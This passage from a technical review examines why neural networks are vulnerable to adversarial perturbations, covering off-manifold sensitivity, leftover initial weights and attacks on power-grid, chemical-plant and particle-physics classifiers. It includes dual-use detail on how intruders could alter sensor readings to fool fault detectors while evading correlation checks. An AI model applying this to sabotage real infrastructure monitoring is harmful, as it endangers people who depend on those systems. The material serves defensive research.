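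For 10,000 images per network, Mouton found a nearby point on the decision boundary and expressed the step from the image to that point in terms of the principal components of the training data. Averaging the absolute sizes gave the share of the perturbation along each component. The pattern was similar in most of the networks:

| Components | Share of the data's variance | Share of the perturbations |
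|---|---|---|
| Top | 70% | about 1% or less |
| Middle | 29% | largest per component |
| Lowest | 1% | 40–80% in total, but little per component |

The attacks clearly avoided the directions in which images vary most, but they did not concentrate on the directions of least variance either. In the Gaussian model, the smallest perturbation that reaches the boundary is proportional to Δₖ/vₖ along each component, so it would be largest where the variance vₖ is smallest if the class differences Δₖ were similar in size along all the components. A peak in the middle would mean that further down, the differences the network has learned shrink faster than the variance. The middle components have fairly little natural variation, but their class differences are still large enough to learn. Deep networks are not linear, so this is only a plausible reading.

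The total for the lowest components is large partly because it sums absolute sizes, which favours groups with many small entries. If one component contributes 1 and a thousand others contribute 0.01 each, the small ones make up 91 per cent of the sum of absolute sizes but only 9 per cent of the squared Euclidean length. Anyone who repeats the analysis on a sensor model should use squared sizes, and should also divide the step along each component by that component's standard deviation to indicate how unusual the perturbation would look to somebody monitoring the data.

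Mouton's work also contains indirect evidence of tilting in deep networks. In a benchmark that measures how well a property of a trained network predicts its accuracy on new data, the ordinary distance to the decision boundary scored only 5.7 on average, while the distance within the few highest-variance components scored 28.1. We would expect this if a boundary can move close to the data along low-variance directions with little effect on accuracy.

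For power grids, the label should determine which components matter. If the label depends only on the state, and the noise is independent and equally large in every channel, the best linear classifier for Gaussian data puts no weight on off-manifold directions, which make up 45 of the 72 directions on the 14-bus grid. Any sensitivity there comes from fitting noise or from initial weights that training never removed. A detector of falsified readings, however, must be sensitive along off-manifold directions, because genuine measurements are consistent with one another and inconsistency is the evidence of falsification. An intruder who can make small coordinated changes to many channels can use this sensitivity to hide.

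## Why training leaves networks sensitive in directions absent from the data

Training cannot correct a network's response to changes that never occur in its training data. If two sensors on the same bus always agreed exactly, no training example would contain a difference between them. The network would still respond to such a difference, and its response would depend largely on the random weights it started with.

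Data on the manifold cannot determine, even in principle, how a network responds to perturbations off it. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) cites a 2020 theorem by Anders and colleagues. It shows that if a smooth data manifold has fewer dimensions than the input space, a function can be zero everywhere on the manifold and still have almost any gradient at right angles to it. Adding such a function to a network would not change its outputs on noise-free readings, but could make it extremely sensitive to off-manifold perturbations. The architecture, starting weights and training algorithm determine which of these equally accurate functions the network learns.

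### Weights that training does not change

Each neuron in the first layer computes a weighted sum w · z of the channels. For one training input z, the gradient of the loss J with respect to the neuron's weights is

∂J/∂w = s z,

where the number s measures how strongly the loss depends on that neuron's sum. Gradient descent therefore changes w by a multiple of z. After any number of steps, the total change in w is a weighted sum of training inputs. If all the training inputs lie in a subspace, the total change lies in it too, and the component of w at right angles to the subspace keeps its starting value. This leftover component has no effect on the output for any training input, so it has no effect on the loss either.

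Suppose two sensors always give identical readings. A neuron starts with weights of 0.8 and −0.5 on them, and the task requires the two weights to add to 2. Every training step changes both weights by the same amount, so they end at 1.65 and 0.35. Weights of 1 and 1 would give the same answers on all the data. But if an attacker raises the first reading by 0.1 and lowers the second by 0.1, the trained neuron's weighted sum changes by 0.13, while with equal weights it would stay the same.

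The argument holds for any number of layers after the first, and for gradient descent with small batches or momentum. It can fail for Adam, a popular optimiser that rescales each weight's step separately, because the rescaled steps may not lie in the subspace. Weights connecting exact duplicate sensors to the same unit would still receive identical steps.

### How much sensitivity remains

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, calculated the sensitivity that remains after training. Their network has d inputs and h hidden neurons:

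N(z) = u₁σ(w₁ · z) + … + u_hσ(w_h · z),

where σ is the ReLU function. Each first-layer weight starts at a random value with variance 1/d. The output weights u are +1/√h or −1/√h at random, and training leaves them fixed. The training data lie in a subspace with ℓ directions at right angles to it. At any point of the subspace where k neurons are active, the off-manifold part of the gradient has a length of at least

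√(kℓ/(2hd))

with probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16).

The leftover part of each neuron's weights did not affect training or which neurons are active, so it is still random. Its ℓ entries have variance 1/d, so its squared length is about ℓ/d. The sum of k such vectors, each multiplied by ±1/√h, has a squared length of about kℓ/(hd), and the theorem guarantees at least half of that.

If half the neurons are active, the typical gradient length is 0.56 for the 14-bus grid, which has 72 channels and 45 off-manifold directions, and 0.58 for the 118-bus grid, which has 700 channels and 465 off-manifold directions. More redundancy hardly lengthens the gradient, because ℓ/d, the fraction of directions that are off-manifold, is already well over half. Doubling the redundancy of the 14-bus grid would lengthen the gradient by only 14 per cent.

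The number of channels has a greater effect on the change needed in each channel. Suppose the output is 2, which corresponds to 88 per cent confidence, and the gradient stays constant. An off-manifold attacker would then have to change each channel by about 0.42 standard deviations on the 14-bus grid, but by only 0.13 on the 118-bus grid. By this estimate, leftover weights alone could not explain why a model of the smaller grid fails when an attacker changes each channel by a tenth of its standard deviation, but they could contribute substantially to such failures on a large grid.

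A second theorem covers actual changes of label. Melamed and colleagues built a perturbation by adding the leftover weights of all neurons with negative output weights and subtracting those of all neurons with positive ones. Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so a step in this direction raises the sum of every negative neuron and lowers that of every positive one. The same direction, reversed if the current answer is negative, works for every reading. It changes the label at a length of at most

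8√2 · |N(z)| · (h/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

where k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weights oppose the current answer.

This theorem guarantees little for real grids. It requires ℓ to be at least 32(h − 1)log(h²d), so the 118-bus grid, with 465 off-manifold directions, meets the condition only for a network with two hidden neurons. Melamed and colleagues attribute the condition to their method of proof. The constant in the theorem's bound is also large. If a quarter of the neurons are active and oppose the answer, the bound for the 118-bus grid is about 56 times the output, while a typical standardised input has a length of only 26. The perturbation becomes small relative to the input only when d is very large, because the length of a typical input grows as √d and the outputs of the least confident training points grow much more slowly.

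### Smaller starting weights and weight decay

The off-manifold gradient is proportional to the size of the starting weights. If their standard deviation is β, the gradient's length is at most β√(2kℓ/h) with high probability. Melamed and colleagues show that lowering β from the usual 1/√d to 1/(d√2) reduces this length to at most 1/√d. An attacker would then need an off-manifold perturbation about as long as the input to change an output of ordinary size. With 72 channels, lowering β this way means dividing the starting weights by 12.

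Weight decay shrinks the leftover weights during training, but it can be very slow. With step size η and decay strength λ, each step multiplies these weights by 1 − ηλ, and the data do not offset the shrinkage. Reducing them by a factor of 12 takes about 50,000 steps with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, and about 2.5 million with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) trained a digit classifier with the second pair of settings for about 12,000 steps, which would shrink leftover weights by about 1 per cent.

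To test the effect of the starting weights, Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in a 784-dimensional space, and on MNIST digits reduced to 32 principal components. They divided the first layer's starting weights by increasing factors and then attacked 200 points. With smaller starting weights, off-manifold and unrestricted attacks needed larger perturbations, while attacks within the data's subspace needed perturbations of almost the same size. This matches the theory's prediction, even though the theorem doesn't cover networks this deep.

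### The gap between inputs and intrinsic dimensions

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2024) objects that leftover weights matter only because training is finite. Once a network classifies every training point correctly, further training on the logistic loss increases the trained weights without limit while the leftover weights stay the same, so the leftover share tends to zero. But practical training runs may stop far short of this limit. Melamed and colleagues point out that the loss gradient shrinks exponentially as the network's outputs grow, so training effectively stops while the outputs are still moderate.

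Haldar and colleagues offer an explanation that does not depend on the starting weights. They model the data as clusters, each with one label. Within a cluster, readings from the d channels vary in only r intrinsic dimensions, leaving a gap of g = d − r. Each cluster also has its own random shift, with variance τ² in every channel, and the readings contain a little noise. In this model, a fully trained network's off-manifold weights are weighted sums of the shifts and the noise.

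They proved that two kinds of attack exist for typical readings, and derived upper bounds on the perturbations needed. Leaving out constants and the number of clusters, the bounds are:

| Attack | Euclidean size | Largest change to one channel |
|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold | r/√(gτ²) | r√(log 2g)/(gτ) |
| On-manifold | √(r/(2 + τ²)) | (√r + τ√(log 2r))/(2 + τ²) |

The model allows τ² to be at most about r/d. At that maximum, as the dimension gap grows, the largest change an off-manifold attack makes to any one channel falls towards zero, but the attack's Euclidean size levels off. The Euclidean bound for on-manifold attacks is similar to that size or slightly smaller. The dimension gap therefore makes off-manifold attacks clearly easier than on-manifold ones only if the budget limits the change per channel.

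"Off-manifold" is used unusually here, for a direction that is closer to a low-variance one carrying information about the class than to one entirely absent from the data. The attack moves a reading along the sum of the clusters' shifts, each with the sign of its cluster's label. A cluster's shift is the same for all its readings, so it adds no variation within the cluster, but it does help distinguish the clusters.

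The decline in the change per channel also depends on how the model scales the data. In the model, adding channels leaves the total length of a reading almost unchanged, so the signal in each channel becomes fainter. With standardised sensors, each new channel adds a full-sized signal. Converting the bound to standard-deviation units multiplies it by about √(d/r), which cancels the decline. A small grid is also far from meeting the theorem's conditions. With two clusters, one condition requires gτ² to exceed about 2,900. On the 14-bus grid, meeting it would require shifts eight times as large as the signal in each intrinsic dimension, but another condition requires the shifts to be small.

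In simulations with 100 intrinsic dimensions, Haldar and colleagues found that unrestricted attacks moved increasingly off the manifold as they added inputs. When they kept 2,000 inputs and varied the intrinsic dimension, robustness rose with the intrinsic dimension, so the number of inputs alone could not explain the vulnerability. Smaller starting weights and weight decay helped only slightly, unlike in the experiments by Melamed and colleagues. The two results are compatible because the clusters in the simulations by Haldar and colleagues differed in off-manifold directions, so training could create sensitivity there.

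Haldar and colleagues also added grey borders to MNIST digits, which increased the number of inputs without adding information. The networks became easier to fool, and the effect levelled off as the borders grew. Each border pixel has a constant, nonzero value, so training changes its weight, which acts as an extra constant term. An attacker can exploit that weight by changing the pixel.

### Measuring the direction of attacks

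In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) trained networks to distinguish two concentric circles, with radii of 1 and 3, placed in spaces with more and more dimensions. Each added dimension increased the codimension, the number of independent directions at right angles to the data. A perfect classifier could tolerate any perturbation shorter than 1, but the networks became steadily less robust as the codimension grew.

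They also measured the angle between each FGSM perturbation and the nearest direction perpendicular to the circle. The table's last column gives the share that random directions would produce.

| Codimension | Attacks within 10° | Random directions within 10° |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

The fall in robustness is better evidence of off-manifold sensitivity than the small angles are. At high codimension, almost every direction is nearly perpendicular to the circle, so the small angles don't show that attacks tend to follow off-manifold directions. At codimension 1, attacks clearly do tend to follow the perpendicular direction, but it points straight towards or away from the other circle, so an attack on a perfect classifier would follow it too.

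A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training point, correctly classified almost all of the networks' adversarial examples at every codimension. A perturbation perpendicular to the plane of the circles adds the same amount to the squared distance from every training point, so it doesn't change which point is closest. An attacker can therefore exploit directions absent from the data only if the learning method leaves the model sensitive to them.

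Shamir and colleagues propose a dimpled manifold model of how this sensitivity develops. In this model, training first moves the decision boundary close to the data manifold, then makes shallow dimples in the boundary so that each training point ends up on the correct side. A steep gradient perpendicular to the manifold allows the network to classify points confidently with only shallow dimples, but it also allows an attacker to cross the boundary with a small perturbation.

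They observed both phases in small networks trained on points from a line or a plane. For a 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell during the first few passes through the data and then fluctuated without falling further. This pattern is consistent with the model, though the shape of the boundary cannot be inferred from distance alone.

To study real images, they approximated the manifold with autoencoders, networks that compress an image to a short code and reconstruct the image from that code. They then compared unrestricted attacks with attacks confined to directions on or off this approximate manifold.

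| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Manifold dimensions | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Off-manifold attack, relative to unrestricted | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| On-manifold attack, relative to unrestricted | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| On-manifold attack if the gradient were evenly spread | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |

On-manifold attacks needed perturbations about four to six times as long. But a gradient spread evenly over all directions would produce similar ratios, because so few directions are on the manifold. Only the CIFAR-10 network was more sensitive off the manifold than this baseline predicts, and the MNIST network was much less sensitive than it predicts. The number of off-manifold directions therefore appears to matter more than any extra sensitivity to each one.

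The autoencoder also only approximated the manifold. Its reconstructions differed from the original images by more than the attacks did, according to the distances Shamir and colleagues report. On CIFAR-10, the average distance from the original was 7.9 for reconstructions and about 0.3 for an unrestricted attack. Shamir and colleagues may therefore have counted some directions of normal variation as off-manifold because the autoencoder missed them.

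The dimpled manifold model gives another explanation of the relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues, in which a network learned to classify real images from perturbed images with apparently wrong labels. If the first network's boundary passes just below the cats and just above the dogs, the attack pushes each cat down through the boundary and each dog up through it. A new network that learns to call the lowered cats "dog" and the raised dogs "cat" needs a boundary above the lowered cats and below the raised dogs. That boundary can again pass below the original cats and above the original dogs, so the new network classifies the original images correctly.

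Shamir and colleagues leave open why attacks transfer between networks. Leftover starting weights cannot explain this transfer, because they are unrelated in two networks initialized independently. With 45 off-manifold directions, a perturbation based on one network's leftover weights would typically have about 15 per cent as much effect on the other, and would be as likely to help that network as to harm it. Since attacks on image networks often transfer, something those networks learned from the data must also contribute.

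### Attacks that stay close to the data

Some attacks succeed using only directions in which the data vary. In *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) attacked a CIFAR-10 network that was 92 per cent accurate on clean images. Accuracy fell to 12 per cent when they limited the perturbations to the 500 principal components with the most variance within the image's class. It fell to 22 per cent when they used the 500 components with the least variance and the same Euclidean budget. An unrestricted attack reduced accuracy to 5 per cent.

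Off-manifold directions therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for images. The result is compatible with Mouton's finding that attacks mostly use components with intermediate variance. According to Melamed and colleagues, 216 components account for 95 per cent of the variance in CIFAR-10, so the top 500 probably include many of these intermediate components. But the 22 per cent figure also shows that directions with hardly any variance are enough for a damaging attack.

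Xiao and colleagues also used generative models, which produce an image from a short code, and attacked by changing the code. This reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 3.4 per cent, compared with 5.4 per cent for an ordinary gradient attack. On MNIST, the ordinary attack was stronger, reducing accuracy to 3.9 per cent, compared with 10.7 per cent for the code attack. On ImageNet, both reduced accuracy to almost zero. The comparison is rough because a small change in the code can produce a large change in the image.

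Training networks against each attack gives stronger evidence that there are two separate weaknesses. An MNIST network trained against ordinary attacks was 95.5 per cent accurate under them but only 15.5 per cent accurate under generative attacks. A network trained against generative attacks was 96.8 per cent accurate under them but 2.1 per cent accurate under ordinary ones.

Salvatore and colleagues looked beyond the neighbourhood of the data, at all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. To sample this set, they started from random noise images and followed the gradient until the network was at least 90 per cent confident. They then measured the set's dimension as

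(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)²/(λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where the λs are the variances of the samples along their principal components. This equals the number of components if all have the same variance, and is close to 1 if one component dominates.

The set of images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to a class extends over nearly all the available dimensions. Across 18 networks, the more robust ones had sets with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust had about 250, compared with about 10 for the photographs that people assign to a class. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the set had over 130,000 of the 150,528 available dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples will persist until networks' classes have about as few dimensions as people's.

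The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between networks and people, because people would also recognise drawings and distorted pictures, which a collection of photographs does not include. The search also starts from random noise. If a network is easy to fool, the search ends close to where it began, so the samples still vary in nearly every direction. The high dimension may therefore be partly a consequence of the vulnerability rather than its cause.

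### What real sensor data change

These experiments used images and artificial points, so applying their results to sensors is an inference. The subspace theorem assumes that some directions are completely absent from the data. Redundant sensors create many off-manifold directions, but independent noise adds some variance in all of them. Training can therefore change the weights in these directions, though perhaps slowly.

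A linear model trained on squared error illustrates the effect. If every channel has independent noise e with variance v, the average loss is

average of ½(w · (z + e) − y)² = ½(w · z − y)² + ½v‖w‖².

The last term has the same form as weight decay with strength v. Along an off-manifold direction, where only noise varies, each step multiplies the weights by about 1 − ηv. With a step size of 0.01, halving the leftover weights takes:

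| Noise in each channel, in standard-deviation units | Training steps |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 690,000 |
| 0.05 | 28,000 |
| 0.2 | 1,700 |

The starting weights last longer when the sensors are more precise. They would decay even more slowly in a classifier trained with logistic loss, because the loss becomes flatter as the classifier gains confidence. At 88 per cent confidence, the decay rate is about a tenth of that in the table. Adding fresh random noise during training would speed up the decay. Shamir and colleagues also expect noise to deepen the dimples, since most random noise is off-manifold. Noise recorded once and reused in every pass through a small dataset helps less, because the network can fit it and acquire new spurious weights.

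*Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* (2024) analyses slow learning in cases where the low-variance directions contain useful information. If the classes overlap on the manifold, a classifier needs those directions to separate them fully, but gradient descent learns them slowly and can leave the model vulnerable even when the loss is small. If the classes are well separated on the manifold, training converges quickly without them. The paper suggests second-order methods, which choose a separate step size for each direction but require a lot of computation. Adam adjusts the step size for each channel's weight rather than for each direction, and the slow directions are usually combinations of channels.

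Early stopping should limit the unwanted sensitivity that a network acquires by fitting noise, but preserve more of the unwanted sensitivity that comes from its starting weights. Small starting weights in the first layer would reduce this drawback. No experiment described here tested early stopping together with small starting weights on sensor data.

Standardising each channel leaves the redundant directions in place. If a channel never changed during the training period, subtracting its mean makes it zero in every example. Its weights never change under plain gradient descent, and the network may respond unpredictably when the channel moves. Whitening the data would let training change the weights at similar speeds in all directions, but it would also magnify small physical changes. If a component has a standard deviation of 0.05, a weight of 0.1 after whitening is equivalent to a weight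 of 2 before it.

The physics of a power grid makes the manifold curved, so even noise-free readings can spread over more than 27 linear dimensions. Melamed and colleagues leave curved manifolds as an open problem. If the grid stays near one operating point, the curvature adds only a little variance in the extra directions and may affect training much as weak noise does.

Calculated channels fit the theorem better. If software computes one channel as the sum of several others, the relation holds exactly, regardless of sensor noise. The same is true in electrical impedance tomography if software adjusts the voltages for each current pattern to sum to zero. An attacker can break the relation by editing the network's input directly, but not by falsifying sensor readings before the calculation.

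An engineer can check for leftover weights by saving the first layer's weights before training, then projecting the starting and final weights onto the lowest-variance components of the data. If the two projections are nearly identical along a component to which the output is sensitive, the sensitivity probably comes from the starting weights. The engineer can also train another network on the same data from different starting weights. Sensitivity that comes from the starting weights should change direction, while sensitivity learned from the data, whether useful or spurious, should largely remain.

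## What attacks on models of physical measurements have shown

Small, well-chosen perturbations have misled models of power grids, chemical plants and particle collisions. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulation. Only two of the studies described here attacked models of recorded measurements, one from a particle accelerator and the other from steel plates. Simulation provides correct labels and plenty of examples, but simulated noise is usually simpler than real instrument noise. A model trained on simulated data may therefore be sensitive to changes it would have learned to ignore if it had been trained on data with real noise.

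### Small changes to every input

Work published between 2022 and 2024 mostly used attacks developed for image recognition. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense Methods for Power Quality Recognition*, attacked a convolutional network that detects disturbances in the grid's alternating voltage, such as sags, swells and flicker. Each input was a synthetic waveform of 640 samples, covering ten cycles at 50 hertz. The network sorted these waveforms into 17 classes with 98.5 per cent accuracy. The table gives each perturbation's Euclidean length as a share of the signal's.

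| Attack | Relative length | Signals misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 77% | 88% |
| Several gradient steps, computed for each signal | 0.5% | 98% |
| One universal perturbation for all signals | 2.6% | 74% |

The signals already contained random noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, so the noise's norm was about 3.2 per cent of the signal's. The network worked despite this noise but failed under adversarial perturbations with about a sixth of the noise's norm.

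The results fit the linear explanation only in part. On a linear function, FGSM needs a perturbation at most √640, or about 25, times as long as the shortest one that works, but here the ratio was about 150. Part of the gap is because Tian and colleagues used the same FGSM perturbation size for every signal, including those that needed much less, but the network was probably also far from linear over perturbations that large. The universal perturbation fits the linear explanation better. Tian and colleagues computed it from 8 per cent of the signals, and it worked on most of the others, often by making the network classify them as notches (brief cuts in the waveform).

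Universal perturbations also transferred well. Those computed on a substitute network fooled the target on 73 to 76 per cent of signals, compared with 4 to 5 per cent for perturbations computed signal by signal. This comparison doesn't show that universal perturbations transfer better at equal size, because they were about five times as large and the signal-by-signal attack stops as soon as it crosses the substitute's decision boundary. Adversarial training raised accuracy on a stored set of perturbed signals from 2 to 93 per cent, but lowered accuracy on clean signals to 83 per cent.

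*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (Pozdnyakov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2024) used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as a benchmark since 1993. The networks took 1,664 standardised inputs (52 sensors over 32 time steps) and identified which of 28 faults, if any, had occurred. The table shows the accuracy of three types of network.

| Perturbation of each input, in standard-deviation units | Fully connected | Recurrent | Convolutional |
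|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Random, ±0.015 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| FGSM, 0.015 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Many gradient steps, up to 0.015 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| FGSM transferred from a substitute, 0.015 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Random, ±0.06 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

At this small budget, attacks with many gradient steps did little better than attacks with one, as the linear explanation predicts. At a budget of 0.3, the prediction failed for the recurrent network, which was 30 per cent accurate after one step but only 14 per cent after many.

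More surprisingly, random noise four times as large as aligned changes was enough to have the same effect on the recurrent and convolutional networks. If the networks' sensitivity were spread evenly over all 1,664 inputs, the noise would have to be about √1,664, or 41, times as large. One possible reason is that a few inputs carry most of the sensitivity. A linear model would behave roughly like this if about 16 inputs did. Another possible reason is that the noise was independent at every time step, which makes the signals more jagged than those in the training data.

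*Machine-learned Adversarial Attacks against Fault Prediction Systems in Smart Electrical Grids* (2023) reports that three gradient-based attacks did much more harm than random noise of the same size on all three of its fault-classification tasks.

### Large changes to a few channels

An intruder who has taken over one instrument cannot shift 52 sensors at once, so Zhuo, Shardt and Ge (2022), in *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense*, let the attacker change only one variable, without access to the model's internals. They tested the attack on the Tennessee Eastman process, which is a simulated plant, and on Steel Plates, a set of recorded measurements of steel defects. The attack succeeded almost as often on the simulated plant as the strongest gradient-based white-box attack, which changed every variable, and it succeeded more often than that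 attack on the steel data.

A linear model shows how the two kinds of attack compare. Changing one channel by s moves the output by at most s times the largest absolute weight. To match the effect of changing all n channels by ε, the single change must be larger by a factor of

s/ε = (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|)/max|wᵢ|.

This factor is n if all the weights are equally large, and close to 1 if one channel dominates. Suppose a model reads 52 channels with equal weights, and changing all of them by 0.015 standard deviations is enough to fool it. Changing just one channel by 52 × 0.015 = 0.78 standard deviations would also fool it, and that is well within the channel's normal range. A successful one-variable attack therefore doesn't prove that the model relies too heavily on one channel, because the model may just have a small margin.

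A large change to a single sensor is easier to detect when sensors are correlated. If two sensors have a correlation of 0.99, the difference between their standardised readings has a standard deviation of only 0.14. Shifting one reading by 0.78 is 5.5 times that, so comparing the two sensors would reveal the change, although checking each alone would not. Changing both readings by 0.015 moves their difference by at most 0.03, about a fifth of the standard deviation. Redundant sensors therefore protect better against an intruder who controls one instrument than against one who can edit all the data.

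Research on power grids has examined attacks on a few instruments in more detail. Phasor measurement units (PMUs) use synchronised clocks to record voltage magnitude, voltage angle and frequency at many points of a grid. Bahwal, Kosut and Sankar (2024), in *An Adversarial Approach to Evaluating the Robustness of Event Identification Models*, simulated 1,500 sudden losses of a generator or a load on a synthetic 500-bus grid with 95 PMUs. They trained a logistic regression classifier and a gradient boosting classifier to distinguish generator losses from load losses. The gradient boosting classifier was a sum of many decision trees with one split each.

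Both classifiers worked from features that software extracted from the raw signals. The software broke each event into a few oscillations and described them by their frequency, damping, strength and phase, keeping the strengths and phases only for the PMUs with the strongest response. The attacker shifted these features in a harmful direction, turned them back into signals and substituted those signals at the compromised PMUs. The substituted signals could be much stronger than the originals. The limits allowed an oscillation's strength and frequency each to double, and the attacker also amplified the signals so that the software would select the compromised PMUs.

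A white-box attack that controlled two or three PMUs brought the AUC of both classifiers close to zero. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random event of one class above a random event of the other. Guessing gives 0.5, so an AUC near zero means the attack reversed nearly every ranking. Attacks computed for one classifier and used on the other did less damage, especially to gradient boosting. Logistic regression sometimes did better when the attacker controlled more PMUs, probably because the additional changes, computed for the other model, pushed its output toward the correct class.

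The failure of these simple models supports the view that vulnerability does not require a deep or irregular network. Gradient boosting has no useful gradient, but with one-split trees its output is a sum of separate contributions from each feature, much like a linear model's. An attacker can estimate the harmful direction for each feature and add up the effects. The attack did not have to keep the altered signals consistent with those of neighbouring PMUs, so a check across the grid might have caught it.

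### Perturbations that preserve distributions and correlations

Particle physicists study adversarial perturbations for a different reason. They usually train classifiers on simulated collisions and then apply them to recorded ones, so an error in the simulation can mislead the analysis. To look for such errors, they compare the distribution of each feature and the correlation between each pair of features in simulated and recorded data. In *Shapes are not enough*, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) used an adversary to represent an unknown flaw in the simulation, rather than an intruder, and asked how badly a classifier could fail if the data passed these checks.

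The attacks targeted two kinds of fully connected network, both on simulated events. The first separates collisions that produced a Higgs boson from background, using 30 features such as masses, momenta and angles. The second separates top-quark pairs from W-boson pairs. Its inputs are the momentum and direction of up to 30 particles in a jet (a narrow spray of particles), which give 87 features once three constant ones are removed.

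Most attacks limit the change to each input. This one instead limits the change to the dataset as a whole, using two measures. The Jensen–Shannon distance compares a feature's histogram before and after the attack, and is zero if they are identical. The second measure is the relative change in the correlation matrix C,

Δ = ‖C_attacked − C_clean‖/‖C_clean‖,

where the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

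For each feature of each event, the algorithm uses the sign of the gradient to find the harmful direction and tries steps of several sizes. It chooses the step with the lowest weighted sum of the two measures, or leaves the feature unchanged if every step would exceed set limits. It repeats this for ten rounds but stops changing an event once the network misclassifies it. Bechtle and colleagues report the fooling ratio, the share of events whose predicted class changes, for ten networks per task.

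| | Higgs boson | Jets |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 30 | 87 |
| Average fooling ratio | 0.89 | 0.675 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | below 0.02 in nine of ten runs | 0.045 on average |
| Relative change in the correlation matrix | below 0.2 | 0.182 on average |

The network with more features was harder to fool. The tasks and the attack's limits also differed, so this is weak evidence about the effect of dimension, but it doesn't suggest that the number of inputs determines how easily a network is fooled.

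It is unclear how well hidden the perturbations were. With 87 features, a relative change of 0.182 means a typical correlation coefficient changed by at least 0.02. A coefficient calculated from tens of thousands of events has a statistical error below 0.01, so a formal test might detect the change. Bechtle and colleagues judged the agreement by looking at plots, since neither measure has an established threshold.

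The correlation measure is also insensitive to low-variance directions. If two sensors have a correlation of 0.99, an attacker who doubled the variance of the difference between their readings would lower the correlation to 0.98 and change the correlation matrix by only 0.7 per cent. A model that depends on this difference could fail badly while the matrix barely changed. The attack therefore does not show whether the networks failed along low-variance directions or others.

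The limits also do not restrict individual events. In a dataset with equal numbers of Higgs and background events, an attacker could turn every Higgs event into a background event and vice versa. The combined distributions and correlations would stay the same. A perfect classifier would change all its answers and be right about every new event, yet the fooling ratio would be 1. The actual attack cannot have worked entirely this way, because a second network learned to tell most of the altered events from real ones.

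In another version of the Higgs experiment, Bechtle and colleagues enforced the limits only in a control region and allowed unlimited changes elsewhere. Background events dominate in the control region, and physicists can use it to check the simulation. The fooling ratio was close to 1 outside this region and nearly 0.8 overall, while the distributions and correlations inside it changed little. The high ratio is unsurprising because unlimited changes should fool almost any model. In practice, though, the result means that checks made under one set of conditions cannot validate data recorded under another.

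### Why matching correlations is not enough

A point can be far from the data manifold even if the dataset it belongs to has the right correlations. One reason is that a correlation is an average over many readings, while the laws of physics constrain every reading. The two voltage sensors on one bus in the earlier example have a shared variation of 1 per cent and separate errors of 0.05 per cent, so their correlation is about 0.9975. Suppose an attacker picks one reading in a hundred, raises the first sensor by 0.175 per cent and lowers the second by the same amount. In those readings, the difference between the sensors moves by five times its normal spread. A residual test would flag most of them, but the correlation over the whole dataset falls only to about 0.9969.

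Ordinary correlation also misses nonlinear relations. Bechtle and colleagues give an example with two features, in which background events form a ring around the origin and signal events cluster in the middle. The features are uncorrelated in both classes, although the ring is an obvious pattern. Their attack moved many background events from the ring to the middle and changed the classifier's answer for 35 per cent of them. The altered points left the background's manifold but landed among the signal events. A detector reduced the fooling ratio only to 0.15 because it could not reject the remaining points without also rejecting real signal events.

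Distance correlation is a stricter measure than ordinary correlation because it is zero only if two variables are independent. When Bechtle and colleagues required the attack to preserve distance correlation instead, the fooling ratio on the Higgs task fell. The calculation is slow because it compares every pair of events, so they used only 2,500 altered events to train the detector and 1,000 to test it. Smaller datasets also make the attack harder because each change affects their statistics more. But the original attack still achieved a substantially higher fooling ratio on equally small datasets, so the stricter condition must have contributed to the drop. The stricter condition did not make the altered events noticeably harder to detect.

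Even this condition does not keep points on the manifold, because it covers only two features at a time. Suppose two channels take the values +1 and −1 at random, and a third is always their product. Any two of the three channels are independent, but together they determine the third. If an attacker reverses the sign of the third channel in every reading, each channel's distribution and all the pairwise dependences stay the same, but every altered reading is physically impossible. Relations among three channels are common in electrical data, where power depends on the product of voltage and current.

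### Defending the particle-physics networks

Bechtle and colleagues tested their defences with transferred attacks. They trained copies of each network with the same architecture and data but different starting weights, then computed altered events on one copy and tried them on the others. Transferred attacks suit their purpose because a flaw in a simulation would not be tailored to one network's weights.

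On the Higgs task, the average fooling ratio in this test was about 0.7 without a defence. That average includes one white-box attack among the ten for each copy, so the ratio for the transferred attacks alone was slightly lower. As with image networks, this successful transfer suggests that the networks learned their weaknesses from the data rather than keeping them from their starting weights.

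For adversarial training, they added altered versions of the training events, made with varying attack settings, to the training set and retrained the network. They repeated this ten times for the Higgs task, keeping the altered events from all earlier rounds. The fooling ratio fell to about 0.2 on average, or 0.15 for the best round of each run. The 0.15 figure is somewhat optimistic if they chose the best round using the same events they used to measure its robustness.

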